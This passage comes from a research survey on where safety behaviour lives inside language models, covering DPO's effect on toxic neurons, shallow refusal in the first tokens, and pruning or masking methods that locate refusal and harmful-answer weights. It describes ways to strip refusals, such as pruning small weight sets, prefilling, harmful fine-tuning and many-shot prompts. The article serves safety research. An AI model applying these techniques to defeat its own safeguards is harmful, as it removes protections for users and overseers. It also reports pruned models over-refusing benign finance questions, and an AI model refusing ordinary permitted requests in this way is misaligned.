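The toxic vectors remained after training, but their neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues traced this to an offset, a fairly consistent shift in the residual stream away from the regions where those neurons fire. The offset comes from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but still contributed to it because inactive neurons in GPT-2 usually have slightly negative activations instead of exactly zero. If a neuron's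 activation mᵢ is −0.1 and training changes its value vector by −d, the change adds 0.1d to the stream. Each contribution is negligible alone, but thousands of them add up to the offset.

Multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten raised the toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The mechanism for producing toxic text was clearly still present and usable after DPO. But because a tenfold increase is a large intervention, the result shows only that these neurons can produce toxicity when strongly activated. It does not establish whether DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active.

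Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO makes small, widespread changes to the weights because it penalizes departures from the starting model's outputs. They contrast this with an earlier study of ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks, which found localized changes in late layers. They did not test this explanation by removing the penalty.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, (2024) directly tested the claim about toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly in the toxic direction and set only those neurons to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by reducing the activation of toxic neurons, this should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity.

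| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of the effect, and for very little of it in Llama and Gemma. The subset whose value vectors promote recognizably toxic words accounts for even less. The original account was right that value vectors barely change, since their cosine similarity was again 0.99 in all four models, but it did not fully explain how these small changes reduce toxicity.

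Yang and colleagues found that DPO shifts activations slightly across all MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons came to contribute less to the toxic direction and the rest contributed more, with a net reduction in toxicity. They interpret the split as a balance between opposing effects. But an almost even split is roughly what one would expect along an arbitrary direction, so the proportions alone don't show that the opposing shifts serve a purpose.

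The neurons that moved away from toxicity fall into four groups, according to whether their value vectors point toward or away from the toxic direction and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Training made the neurons pointing toward toxicity less active and those pointing away from it more active. Changing all four groups together lowered toxicity to 0.278 in Llama, close to DPO's 0.241, and lowered it more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral. The four groups include every neuron that moved away from toxicity, or about half the network, which makes this result less surprising.

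A second experiment is more convincing because it did not use the activations after DPO. Yang and colleagues picked the 55% of neurons whose value vectors aligned most closely with the toxic direction, positively or negatively. They then lowered or raised each activation by 1%, depending on the neuron's orientation. In Llama this gave a toxicity score of 0.241, the same as DPO, although the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the originals. Very small changes have a large effect when they are coordinated across most of the network.

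This analysis treats toxicity as a single direction. When it was repeated with three toxic directions in GPT-2, many neurons moved toward toxicity on one direction and away from it on another, and they no longer fit cleanly into the four groups. Later work gives some support to the general picture of a distributed change. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a method that disrupts internal activations worked poorly on toxicity, and it uses a multi-layer objective instead because toxicity is distributed across layers. The survival of harmful abilities is a separate matter from how DPO suppresses them. A later section discusses where those abilities sit in the model, a question that *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) bears on.

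### Low rank and a change to every neuron

A low-rank update can still touch every neuron. Suppose training changes the value vector of neuron i by cᵢw, where w is one fixed direction and cᵢ is a small number. Stacked into a matrix with one row per neuron, the update is

ΔV = cwᵀ

If DPO moves every value vector by the same small amount in one shared direction, the update has rank 1. If each vector instead moves by that amount in its own random direction, the update is close to full rank. The cosine similarities between the original and fine-tuned vectors would look the same in both cases, so we can't infer the update's rank from the DPO toxicity results.

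Tiny weight changes spread across many neurons can shift the residual stream mostly in one direction. If 10,000 neurons each add 0.001 to the stream along a direction w, together they add 10. Along any other direction, where their contributions have random signs, the total would be only about 0.1.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such a shift from DPO. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, summarize an analysis published by Raina and colleagues in 2025. A model's preference for one next token over another depends on its final hidden state h through a dot product:

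log p(y₊) − log p(y₋) = h·(e₊ − e₋)

The vectors e₊ and e₋ are the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. Moving h along their difference increases the preference fastest. Raina and colleagues argue that DPO therefore acts approximately like adding one fixed vector to the hidden state, whatever the prompt. Jafari and colleagues point out that the formula alone doesn't imply this, because the token pair varies between examples. A common direction requires a further local approximation. The offset in GPT-2 is consistent with a fixed vector, but the training in that case had a single, fairly uniform aim.

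A newer measurement of refusal training complicates the claim that safety training changes only a few directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained all the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that reasons step by step before answering, on harmful requests paired with refusals. The updates had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, so the strongest direction held only 1% to 2.5% of the energy. A random 5,120 × 5,120 matrix would have a stable rank of about 1,280, so the updates were still much more concentrated than noise. Without a control, it is unknown whether they were more concentrated than updates from training the same model on harmless data.

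Rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and better preserved their performance in mathematics, science and programming. Adapters on 16 middle layers were often enough. Rank 1 means one direction per matrix, so the whole model still received many separate directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman conclude that full fine-tuning makes unnecessary changes that interfere with reasoning. The advantage largely disappeared when they gave safety training to an instruction-following model instead. In this case, a low-rank update was enough to teach refusal, as it is for ordinary skills, although full fine-tuning did not produce one.

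### A change to the first few words

Safety training can also be compact in time. The same weights produce every token of an answer, but the behavior they produce may change at only a few positions. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the aligned and pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. They supplied both versions with the same harmful answer and measured at each position k how much their predictions for the next token differed:

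D_k = KL(p_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ p_base(· | x, y_<k))

Here x is the request, y_<k is the answer up to that point, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model predicted its continuation much as the pretrained model did.

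The pretrained models could already continue a refusal. The pretrained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Training a model to begin with those words is therefore an easy way to make it look safe, and more than 96% of the aligned models' answers to these requests did begin with a stock refusal. But when an answer began with enough tokens of a harmful response, the aligned models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time.

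This fits the compact switch reading well, since a few tokens determine which of two continuations the model writes, and the pretrained model could already write both. But it doesn't show how many weights control that choice, because an update of any rank, from 1 to full, could change only the first five tokens or all of them. Finding the weights that refusal depends on takes other methods, such as pruning, which the next section covers.

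The training data is part of the cause. People who write example refusals don't normally start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, so the model never learns to recover from a harmful start. Qi and colleagues added examples that do this, and the divergence on harmful text extended deeper into the answer.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a gradient-based explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. When a model learns to imitate a refusal, the training signal on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. An unexpected "I cannot" at the start therefore produces a strong signal. Those opening words make the rest of the refusal easier to predict, so later tokens produce a weaker signal. They prove that the later gradients become negligible if p approaches 1, and they extend the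 argument to DPO.

Real text only partly meets that condition. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then leveled off, but Lyu and colleagues treat values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. A token with a probability of 0.5 still supplies half the maximum signal, and a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens. Their argument explains why later tokens contribute less, but not why they would contribute almost nothing.

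The same unevenness appears when fine-tuning removes safety. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six training steps, the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions had changed most at the first few tokens of its answers.

Recent work still finds shallow alignment in widely used models but shows that training can avoid it. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Llama-3-8B-Instruct are concentrated in the very first output tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current alignment the same way, then trains a model to assess the request before committing to an answer. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions of this model is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to work through safety questions. On safety prompts,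 the trained models diverge strongly from their starting models throughout the reasoning and the final answer, but they diverge very little on general prompts.

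## Which weights refusal depends on

Nearly all of a model's weights take part in computing the first few words of an answer, which can decide whether the model refuses. To find the weights that matter most, researchers use pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero and checking whether the model still refuses. Pruning tests the finished weights W, not the fine-tuning update ΔW, so it can also find weights that safety training never changed. Such a weight can still be essential to refusal, for example because it helps the model detect that a request is about fraud.

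### Scoring weights and directions

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the smallest part of a model that contributes to safety and nothing else. They studied the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat. Removing billions of weights one at a time would take too long, so they estimated each weight's importance with SNIP, a method from research on compressing networks. Let L be the loss on a refusal, which is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the refusal after a harmful request. Setting the weight Wᵢⱼ to zero changes the loss by approximately −Wᵢⱼ·∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ. The SNIP score is the size of this change, averaged over a sample of requests and refusals:

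I(Wᵢⱼ) = |Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.01, the absolute value of their product. The method takes little compute because a single backward pass per example gives the gradients for all the weights. However, it scores each weight separately, so it can miss weights that compensate for each other when one is removed. It also ignores the product's sign, so a weight that hinders refusal can score as high as one that supports it.

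A high score doesn't mean that a weight is specific to safety. To turn down a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request and write a grammatical reply, and it needs the same abilities for harmless requests. Wei and colleagues therefore scored every weight a second time on ordinary instructions and answers, and took the set difference:

safety-critical weights = (top q% for refusals) − (top p% for ordinary answers)

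The rank version, ActSVD, works with directions instead of single weights. Let X hold the inputs that a matrix W receives while the model writes refusals. The singular value decomposition of WX gives the output directions that are most active during refusals, and Πₛ is the projection onto them. Πᵤ is the corresponding projection for ordinary answers. The part to remove is

D = (I − Πᵤ)ΠₛW

Πₛ keeps the part of the output that lies in the refusal directions, and I − Πᵤ then removes any of that part that also lies in the ordinary directions. Subtracting D changes W by a low-rank matrix, so the change could be stored as a LoRA adapter. The "ranks" in these results count directions in the output of W on particular text, not singular directions of a fine-tuning update.

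### Removing parts of Llama-2-chat

Wei and colleagues measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of 100 harmful requests that the model did not refuse. They measured general ability by average accuracy on six question-answering and reasoning tests, on which the intact 7B model scored 0.58.

After the set difference, removing under 3% of the weights brought attack success close to 100% while accuracy stayed above 0.5. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix had a similar effect. In one case, attack success was 71% under ordinary use, with accuracy at 0.58. Attack success rose to 97% when the requests carried a suffix optimized to defeat safety training, and to 91% when one compliant answer in five attempts counted as a success. The 13B model gave similar results.

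These small shares still cover many weights and directions. Three percent of 7 billion weights is about 200 million, and 100 ranks in each of the 7B model's 224 such matrices would total more than 20,000 directions. The accuracy threshold is also lenient. Three of the six tests offer two options and three offer four, so random guessing would score about 0.375. A model that scores 0.5 has kept only about 60% of the original's margin over guessing. The rank result is stronger evidence that some parts of the model matter mainly for refusal, because accuracy did not fall.

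Without the separation step, removing only the top safety rank from each matrix cut accuracy from 0.58 to 0.38, about the level of guessing. Removing the top-scoring safety weights without the set difference cut it to about 0.35. The direction most active during a refusal evidently also supports almost everything else the model does.

Part of this entanglement arises because ActSVD ranks directions by how much they contribute to the output during refusals. A refusal is mostly ordinary English, so the strongest direction may be one that all text uses. The result shows that a direction's importance for refusal is a poor guide to whether it is specific to refusal. The projected removal suggests that refusal and general ability don't share all their weights, and the entanglement doesn't show that they do. Wei and colleagues also found less overlap between safety and general ability in the MLP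 matrices than in the attention matrices. A model with accuracy near chance is weak evidence about refusal, because a model that can't write sentences can't refuse either.

### Why probing attention heads failed

Wei and colleagues compared their method with probing, a common way to locate information in a network. The 7B model has 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. For each head, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions using only that head's output. More than half of the classifiers were over 95% accurate. But for the same loss of general accuracy, pruning the heads with the most accurate classifiers removed fewer refusals than pruning the weights selected by the set difference.

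A probe can detect information in a head, but it doesn't test whether the model uses that head to decide whether to refuse. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in topic and vocabulary, so a probe on any head that carries information about the topic will classify them accurately. Because hundreds of heads score near the maximum, ranking them by probe accuracy hardly separates the heads that refusal depends on from the rest.

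Attention heads can matter too. Zhou and colleagues (2025), cited in *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), selected heads by their causal effect on safety and raised attack success on Llama-2 from 4% to 64% by removing just one. The architecture also suggests a role for attention. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that an MLP neuron can't compare tokens, so it can only transform a safety signal already in the residual stream. A neuron could still respond to the word "bomb" at that word's own position, but recognizing that "design" and "bomb" are dangerous together requires attention to combine information from the two words first.

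### What counts as a lost refusal

Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the stock phrases of a refusal. This measure can misclassify safe answers that lack those phrases as harmful. Liu and colleagues switched off 50 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, or 0.014% of the total, which changed the form of the answer on 80% of 520 harmful requests. On 57% of the requests, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal and unethical. Only three answers gave harmful help, and all three included disclaimers.

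The 50 neurons controlled the wording of the refusal far more than the decision to withhold help. A phrase-based score could count many of the warnings as successful attacks. In a smaller test with answers cut off after 60 tokens, Liu and colleagues themselves counted 12 of 14 refusals as changing to compliance when they switched off the same number of neurons. The Llama-2-chat figures could be inflated in the same way, although later work with a stricter judge also found small sets of units whose removal ends most refusals.

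The thresholds are another source of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues searched a grid of values for p and q, and for their rank equivalents, and reported percentages for the best combinations. These results show that a set this small exists for one model family and one set of test prompts, but they don't show that the model has a natural boundary at 3%.

The selected weights also depend on the examples used to score them. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the scoring with ten datasets of harmful requests on four models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen families. They measured overlap as the number of weights selected with all ten datasets divided by the number selected with at least one. For SNIP, the overlap was 0.28 to 0.46, and it fell to 0.15 to 0.26 after the set difference. Datasets about similar kinds of harm tended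 to select more similar weights.

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. But their overlap measure is strict, because a weight missing from one of the ten sets doesn't count as shared. The overlap could be 0.2 even if all ten sets shared a core making up about 70% of each, as long as the remaining 30% was different in every set. The results rule out a fixed list of safety weights that any dataset would reveal, but a sizable common core is still possible.

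### Copying activations from an aligned model

Removing part of a model tests whether that part is necessary for refusal. It can't show whether the part is sufficient, since a model may also stop refusing when it loses something that only supports the mechanism. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested sufficiency in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then gave each model safety training with DPO. They ranked the MLP neurons by how much their activations during answer generation differed between the versions with and without safety training.

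Next, they had the version without safety training generate answers while they replaced the values of its top 20,000 neurons. At each token, both models processed the text so far, and these neurons took the values they had in the DPO version. They were 5.7% of all neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. A separate model scored the answers for harm, with lower scores meaning safer answers, so the result doesn't depend on stock phrases.

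| Test prompts | Model | Before DPO | With copied activations | After DPO | Share of DPO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Llama-2-7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| BeaverTails | Mistral-7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| BeaverTails | Gemma-7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| HarmBench | Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| HarmBench | Mistral-7B | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
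| HarmBench | Gemma-7B | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

Chen and colleagues report that the copied activations restored over 90% of the DPO models' safety. That figure matches the ratio of the raw BeaverTails scores (−12.6 is 93% of −13.6). The recovery ranges from 71% to 102% of the improvement that DPO produced across these two test sets. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons, matched layer by layer, had no effect. Training with five random seeds gave sets of neurons that overlapped by over 95%.

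The neurons were not specific to safety. When Chen and colleagues trained other copies of the models to be more helpful, largely the same neurons changed most, and about 15,000 were common to both sets. Copying the helpful model's activations for these shared neurons into the safety-trained model made it more helpful and less safe, and copying in the opposite direction did the reverse. The value vectors of the top safety neurons in Llama-2 didn't promote words about safety, and some promoted food words, conjunctions or closing brackets. As in the DPO experiments on toxicity, safety here seems to depend more on how strongly shared neurons fire than on neurons used only for safety.

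Two features of the design limit what the result shows. First, the copied values came from a safety-trained model that had already processed the request, so they may encode the refusal without showing where the model computed it. Second, the training method, (IA)³, only rescaled activations inside the MLPs, so safety training could act only through MLP neurons. This made it likely from the start that those neurons would account for its effect. Chen and colleagues note that full fine-tuning might behave differently.

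### Transplanting part of the update

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights instead of activations. They replaced some of the matrices in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with those of RealSafe-R1-7B, a version with safety training. Replacing only some matrices applies ΔW to those matrices and not to the rest, so the experiment tests the fine-tuning update directly. They used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered.

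The hybrid refused 61 of the 100 requests with all the MLP matrices replaced, and 8 with all the attention matrices replaced instead. The remaining refusals apparently require both kinds of change. In this architecture, the MLP matrices hold about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices, which weakens the evidence that refusal is localized in the MLPs. A comparison with equal numbers of transplanted weights would be more informative.

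No small part of the MLPs was enough to produce most of the refusals. Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into seven blocks of four layers, and the best single block produced 13 refusals. Adding the other blocks in the order that helped most raised the count to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, but the last block lowered it to 61, so the blocks' effects are not additive. The hybrid with all seven blocks also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, which were chosen because the safety-trained model wrongly refused them.

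In a second pair of models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, no single MLP block produced more than 2 refusals on any set of 30 requests, while all the MLP matrices together produced 4 to 21. This update was not concentrated in a few layers or a few matrices, although the change to each matrix could still have had low rank.

### Learning which units to keep

SNIP scores each weight individually, while newer methods search for a set of units that work together. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) froze the model's weights and gave each attention head and MLP neuron an on/off mask. They then used gradient descent to split the network into one part that refuses harmful requests and another that answers them, with a penalty to keep the refusing part small.

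In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9%. On a benchmark not used to train the masks, it rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The model Llama Guard classified the answers as safe or unsafe, so a warning in place of a stock refusal shouldn't count as a successful attack. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.7% to 64.2%.

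Yu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping only a small circuit and switching off all other heads and neurons. The circuit that passed contained 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons in Llama, and 0.87% and 9.10% in Qwen3-8B. So even in the same model, the set whose removal ends refusal differs in size from the set that can avoid harmful answers on its own. The reverse test is also easier to pass than it appears, because the Llama circuit's attack success rate of 0% could also be achieved by a network that produced only gibberish.

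A follow-up, *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such circuits exist before safety training by training masks on pretrained models, which already refuse some harmful requests. Pretrained Llama-3-8B refused 48% of a set of harmful requests. A circuit with 0.74% of its MLP units refused every request in the set, and the rest of the network refused none. On a different benchmark, removing the circuit raised attack success from 48% to 91%, much more than removing the same number of random units did. The same pattern appeared in pretrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

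This supports the compact switch reading, since it suggests that safety training has something already in the model to strengthen. But learning a mask is a kind of training. The Llama model has about a million units to switch on or off, so the optimizer might assemble a refusing circuit from parts that don't normally work together. The 100% refusal rate was measured only on harmful requests, so a circuit that refused everything would also score 100%. The removal test is better evidence, because it shows that the pretrained model's own refusals depend on these units.

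The circuit isn't unique. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same checkpoint, the circuits shared only 26% of their combined units. This is far more than the 0.4% or so that random sets of that size would share, but several different sets of units could still serve as the circuit. Results also differ on how deep in the network refusal lies. In Zong and colleagues' transplants, the most useful MLP block was in the second quarter of the network in both model pairs. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) traces refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly to early layers and the last one, and the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B were all in the last fifth. These methods measure different things, such as the effect of a transplant or the influence on the first word, which may be why they don't point to a single location.

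Yu and colleagues then tested whether the location matters for learning to refuse. They restricted a LoRA update to the rows of the weight matrices that belong to the circuit:

W′ = W + MBA

M is a diagonal matrix with ones for the circuit's rows and zeros elsewhere, so the update is low-rank and sparse. The control trains the same number of rows, chosen at random. The table gives attack success on HarmBench, averaged over four runs for the trained models.

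| Model | Before training | Random rows | Circuit rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 20.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.0% | 19.8% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 12.6% | 5.4% |

Training the circuit worked better in all three models, but training random rows also taught them much of the behavior. With DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, both approaches reached 0%. A model can evidently learn to refuse through any of many small sets of weights. This may be why freezing the safety-critical weights did little to protect Llama-2-chat from further fine-tuning, as a later section describes.

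If many different sets of weights can produce refusal, developers may be able to make it depend less on any one of them. Wei and colleagues suggested making safety-critical regions harder to isolate. *Mask2Shield* (2026) applies this idea by training a model to refuse while its main safety neurons are set to zero, so the model has to learn to refuse using the rest of the network.

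## Which weights harmful answers depend on

The weights a model uses to write harmful answers may be quite different from those it uses to refuse. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad and colleagues (2026) searched for the weights behind harmful answers. If a small set of weights matters for harmful answers and little else, a small fine-tuning update could target those weights to turn them on or off.

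### Keeping the sign of the score

Their method, B-TAP, builds on the SNIP score and the set difference that Wei and colleagues applied to refusal. The main change is that it keeps the score's sign, which shows whether setting a weight to zero would make a harmful answer less likely, because the weight was helping to produce it, or more likely, because the weight was suppressing it. A search with the unsigned score would delete both kinds of weight, with partly opposite effects.

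B-TAP selects only the weights that help produce harmful answers. It then excludes any that also score highly on ordinary instructions and answers. This second step ignores the sign of the score, because a large influence in either direction is a reason to leave a weight alone.

The scoring requires harmful answers, which aligned models rarely write. So Orgad and colleagues disabled each model's refusals by pruning, collected its answers to 412 harmful requests, and scored the weights on those answers. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. In these models they set about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters to zero. That is at most a few hundred thousand weights, compared with about 200 million in the refusal set that Wei and colleagues removed from Llama-2-chat.

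### How far harmful answers fall

A model that refuses everything looks harmless even if it can still write harmful answers, so the tests had to get past refusal. One attack, prefilling, supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Another removes the model's refusal weights. The StrongREJECT classifier scored the answers from 0 (a refusal or a harmless reply) to 1 (full and specific help with the request).

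With both attacks combined, pruning could lower the score by 92% to 97% while reducing performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, by at most 10 percentage points. Those score reductions come from validation requests in the same dataset as the scoring examples. The effect was weaker on requests from a different dataset. Under the combined attack, the pruned Llama model scored 0.35, compared with 0.67 for the unpruned one, and the two pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46, the higher of which still represents a good deal of harmful help.

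Pruning did better against some other attacks. When the attacker translated the requests and added a role-play instruction, pruning lowered scores in all three models from 0.15–0.34 to 0.002 or less. Another attack fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies. With 256 exchanges, pruning lowered the Qwen models' scores from 0.29 and 0.24 to about 0.02 and 0.01, but Llama's only from 0.43 to 0.24. With 16 exchanges, pruning did not help Llama.

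The pruned models often fail to write harmful answers because their text becomes incoherent. Under attack, some repeat a single letter or a vague warning. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the coherence of answers to harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the coherence of trivia answers fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. The damage is therefore fairly specific to harmful requests, but the low harm scores don't show that the model gives safe advice instead.

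*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) similarly reports that removing parameters associated with unsafe behavior substantially reduced unsafe answers, with minimal loss of general ability. It identified those parameters with a score that doesn't use gradients.

### Whether any skill would separate this well

Deleting so few weights might have little effect on general ability whichever ones they are, so Orgad and colleagues also deleted random sets with the same number of weights in every matrix as the top-ranked set and nearly the same distribution of magnitudes. Neither harmful answers nor general ability changed noticeably. Deleting the next-ranked weights instead of the top-ranked ones reduced harmful answers, but by less, and the difference grew with stronger attacks and larger models.

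A more demanding control applied the same method to factual knowledge, scoring weights on the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions and deleting the highest-scoring weights over a range of thresholds. In all three models, trivia accuracy and harmful answers fell together, roughly in proportion. Deleting weights could sharply reduce harmful answers with little loss of trivia accuracy, but could not sharply reduce trivia accuracy without also reducing harmful answers.

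This shows that B-TAP cannot isolate every ability it is applied to. It is weaker evidence that harmful answers are unusually easy to isolate, because factual recall is a very broad ability that harmful answers also need. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities might be just as easy to isolate. A comparison with an ability of similar breadth, such as giving legal advice or writing in verse, would be a better test.

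They also tested whether different kinds of harm depend on the same weights. They scored weights on one category of harmful request, after removing every request that also belonged to the category they planned to test. Deleting the selected weights reduced harmful answers in the other category too. The weights selected for different kinds of harm also overlapped more with one another than with the weights selected for trivia.

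This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that safety regions are unstable. One method they tested, which looks for these regions in LoRA adapters, gave an overlap of only 0.01 across ten datasets on Mistral-7B. But different sets of weights can have the same effect. Orgad and colleagues selected one set of Llama weights with Wei and colleagues' method and another with signed scores. The two sets shared only 0.02% of their weights, yet deleting either one removed refusal. Transfer between kinds of harm is therefore better evidence of a common mechanism than shared weights are, though it doesn't identify a unique set of weights.

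### Refusing, recognizing and explaining harm

Orgad and colleagues applied the logic of double dissociation to four abilities of language models: writing harmful answers, refusing, recognizing that a request is harmful, and explaining why. In neuropsychology, a double dissociation occurs when one injury impairs ability A and spares B, while a different injury impairs B and spares A. This is a standard argument that the two abilities have separate mechanisms.

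Some of the main results are below. "Flags harmful" and "Clears harmless" are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model classifies correctly. A judge model rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The refusal rows use the signed method.

| Model | Weights removed | Harm score | Flags harmful | Clears harmless | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 0.55 | 99% | 98% | 4.6 |
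| Llama 8B | Harmful answers | 0.04 | 100% | 68% | 4.2 |
| Llama 8B | Refusal | 0.73 | 99% | 61% | 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | None | 0.17 | 99% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Qwen 14B | Harmful answers | 0.00 | 90% | 88% | 3.9 |
| Qwen 14B | Refusal | 0.78 | 63% | 100% | 3.7 |

The intact models and those without the harmful-answer weights received a prefilled opening in these tests. The models without refusal weights didn't need one.

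The models that can no longer write harmful answers still refuse, and removing the ability to refuse leaves models that write harmful answers readily. The sets of weights for the different abilities also hardly overlap.

After the harmful-answer weights were removed, both models could still mostly recognize and explain harm, but less well than before. Llama called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%, and the score for Qwen's explanations fell by more than a point. Removing refusal did similar or greater damage to these abilities. With Wei and colleagues' more aggressive method, Qwen explained that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. Refusal and reasoning about harm evidently aren't independent, even though their weights overlap little.

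Without the prefilled opening, the pruned models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, whereas the intact Llama refused half of them and the intact Qwen almost none. The pruned models were also more cautious about harmless subjects close to forbidden ones. Pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on legitimate personal finance questions from 2% to 70%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model began apologizing in 73% of its answers, though it usually still answered the question. Standard benchmarks would miss this side effect because they contain few such questions.

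### A gate in a few layers, an ability spread across many

The term "gate" for refusal suggests a narrow point that computation must pass through. Orgad and colleagues tested this by restricting each deletion to a run of consecutive layers. They decided in advance to count a run as localized if it covered no more than a quarter of the model and matched the effect of the full deletion to within 0.05 on StrongREJECT.

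For refusal, five to seven consecutive layers were enough in each model, such as layers 11 to 15 of 32 in Llama and 40 to 46 of 64 in the larger Qwen model. No run that short was enough for harmful answers in any model. They required half the layers in Llama, and half were not enough in the Qwen models.

This fits the compact switch reading, in which a local gate controls an ability that extends through much of the network. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the refusal tests used the method of Wei and colleagues, which deletes about 2,600 times as many weights as the signed method. A sixth or a ninth of that set is probably still hundreds of times larger than the whole set for harmful answers.

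Orgad and colleagues caution that pruning this tiny number of weights shows that they are necessary for a behavior, not that they are sufficient for it. The layer search also suggests that the deleted weights don't form one discrete step that pruning removes.

### What changes during training

Orgad and colleagues report that the mechanism that produces harmful answers looks different after safety training, which suggests that the training does more than teach a model to refuse. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which released saved copies from every stage of training. For each copy, they measured how much pruning could reduce the harm score before trivia accuracy fell by 10 points.

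| Stage of OLMo-3-7B | Reduction with prefilling | Reduction with prefilling and refusal weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| First pretraining stage | 47% | not tested |
| Midtraining | 55% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 78% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| DPO | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning appears to work well, but most of the reduction in harmful answers disappears when refusal is removed, because pruning had mostly made the model refuse more. From DPO onward, the reduction persists without refusal. Allowing pruning to lower trivia accuracy by 10 points is generous for a model that answers only about 44% of the questions correctly, but the difference between the two stages remains with a 5-point limit, where the reduction is 39% after supervised fine-tuning and 83% after DPO.

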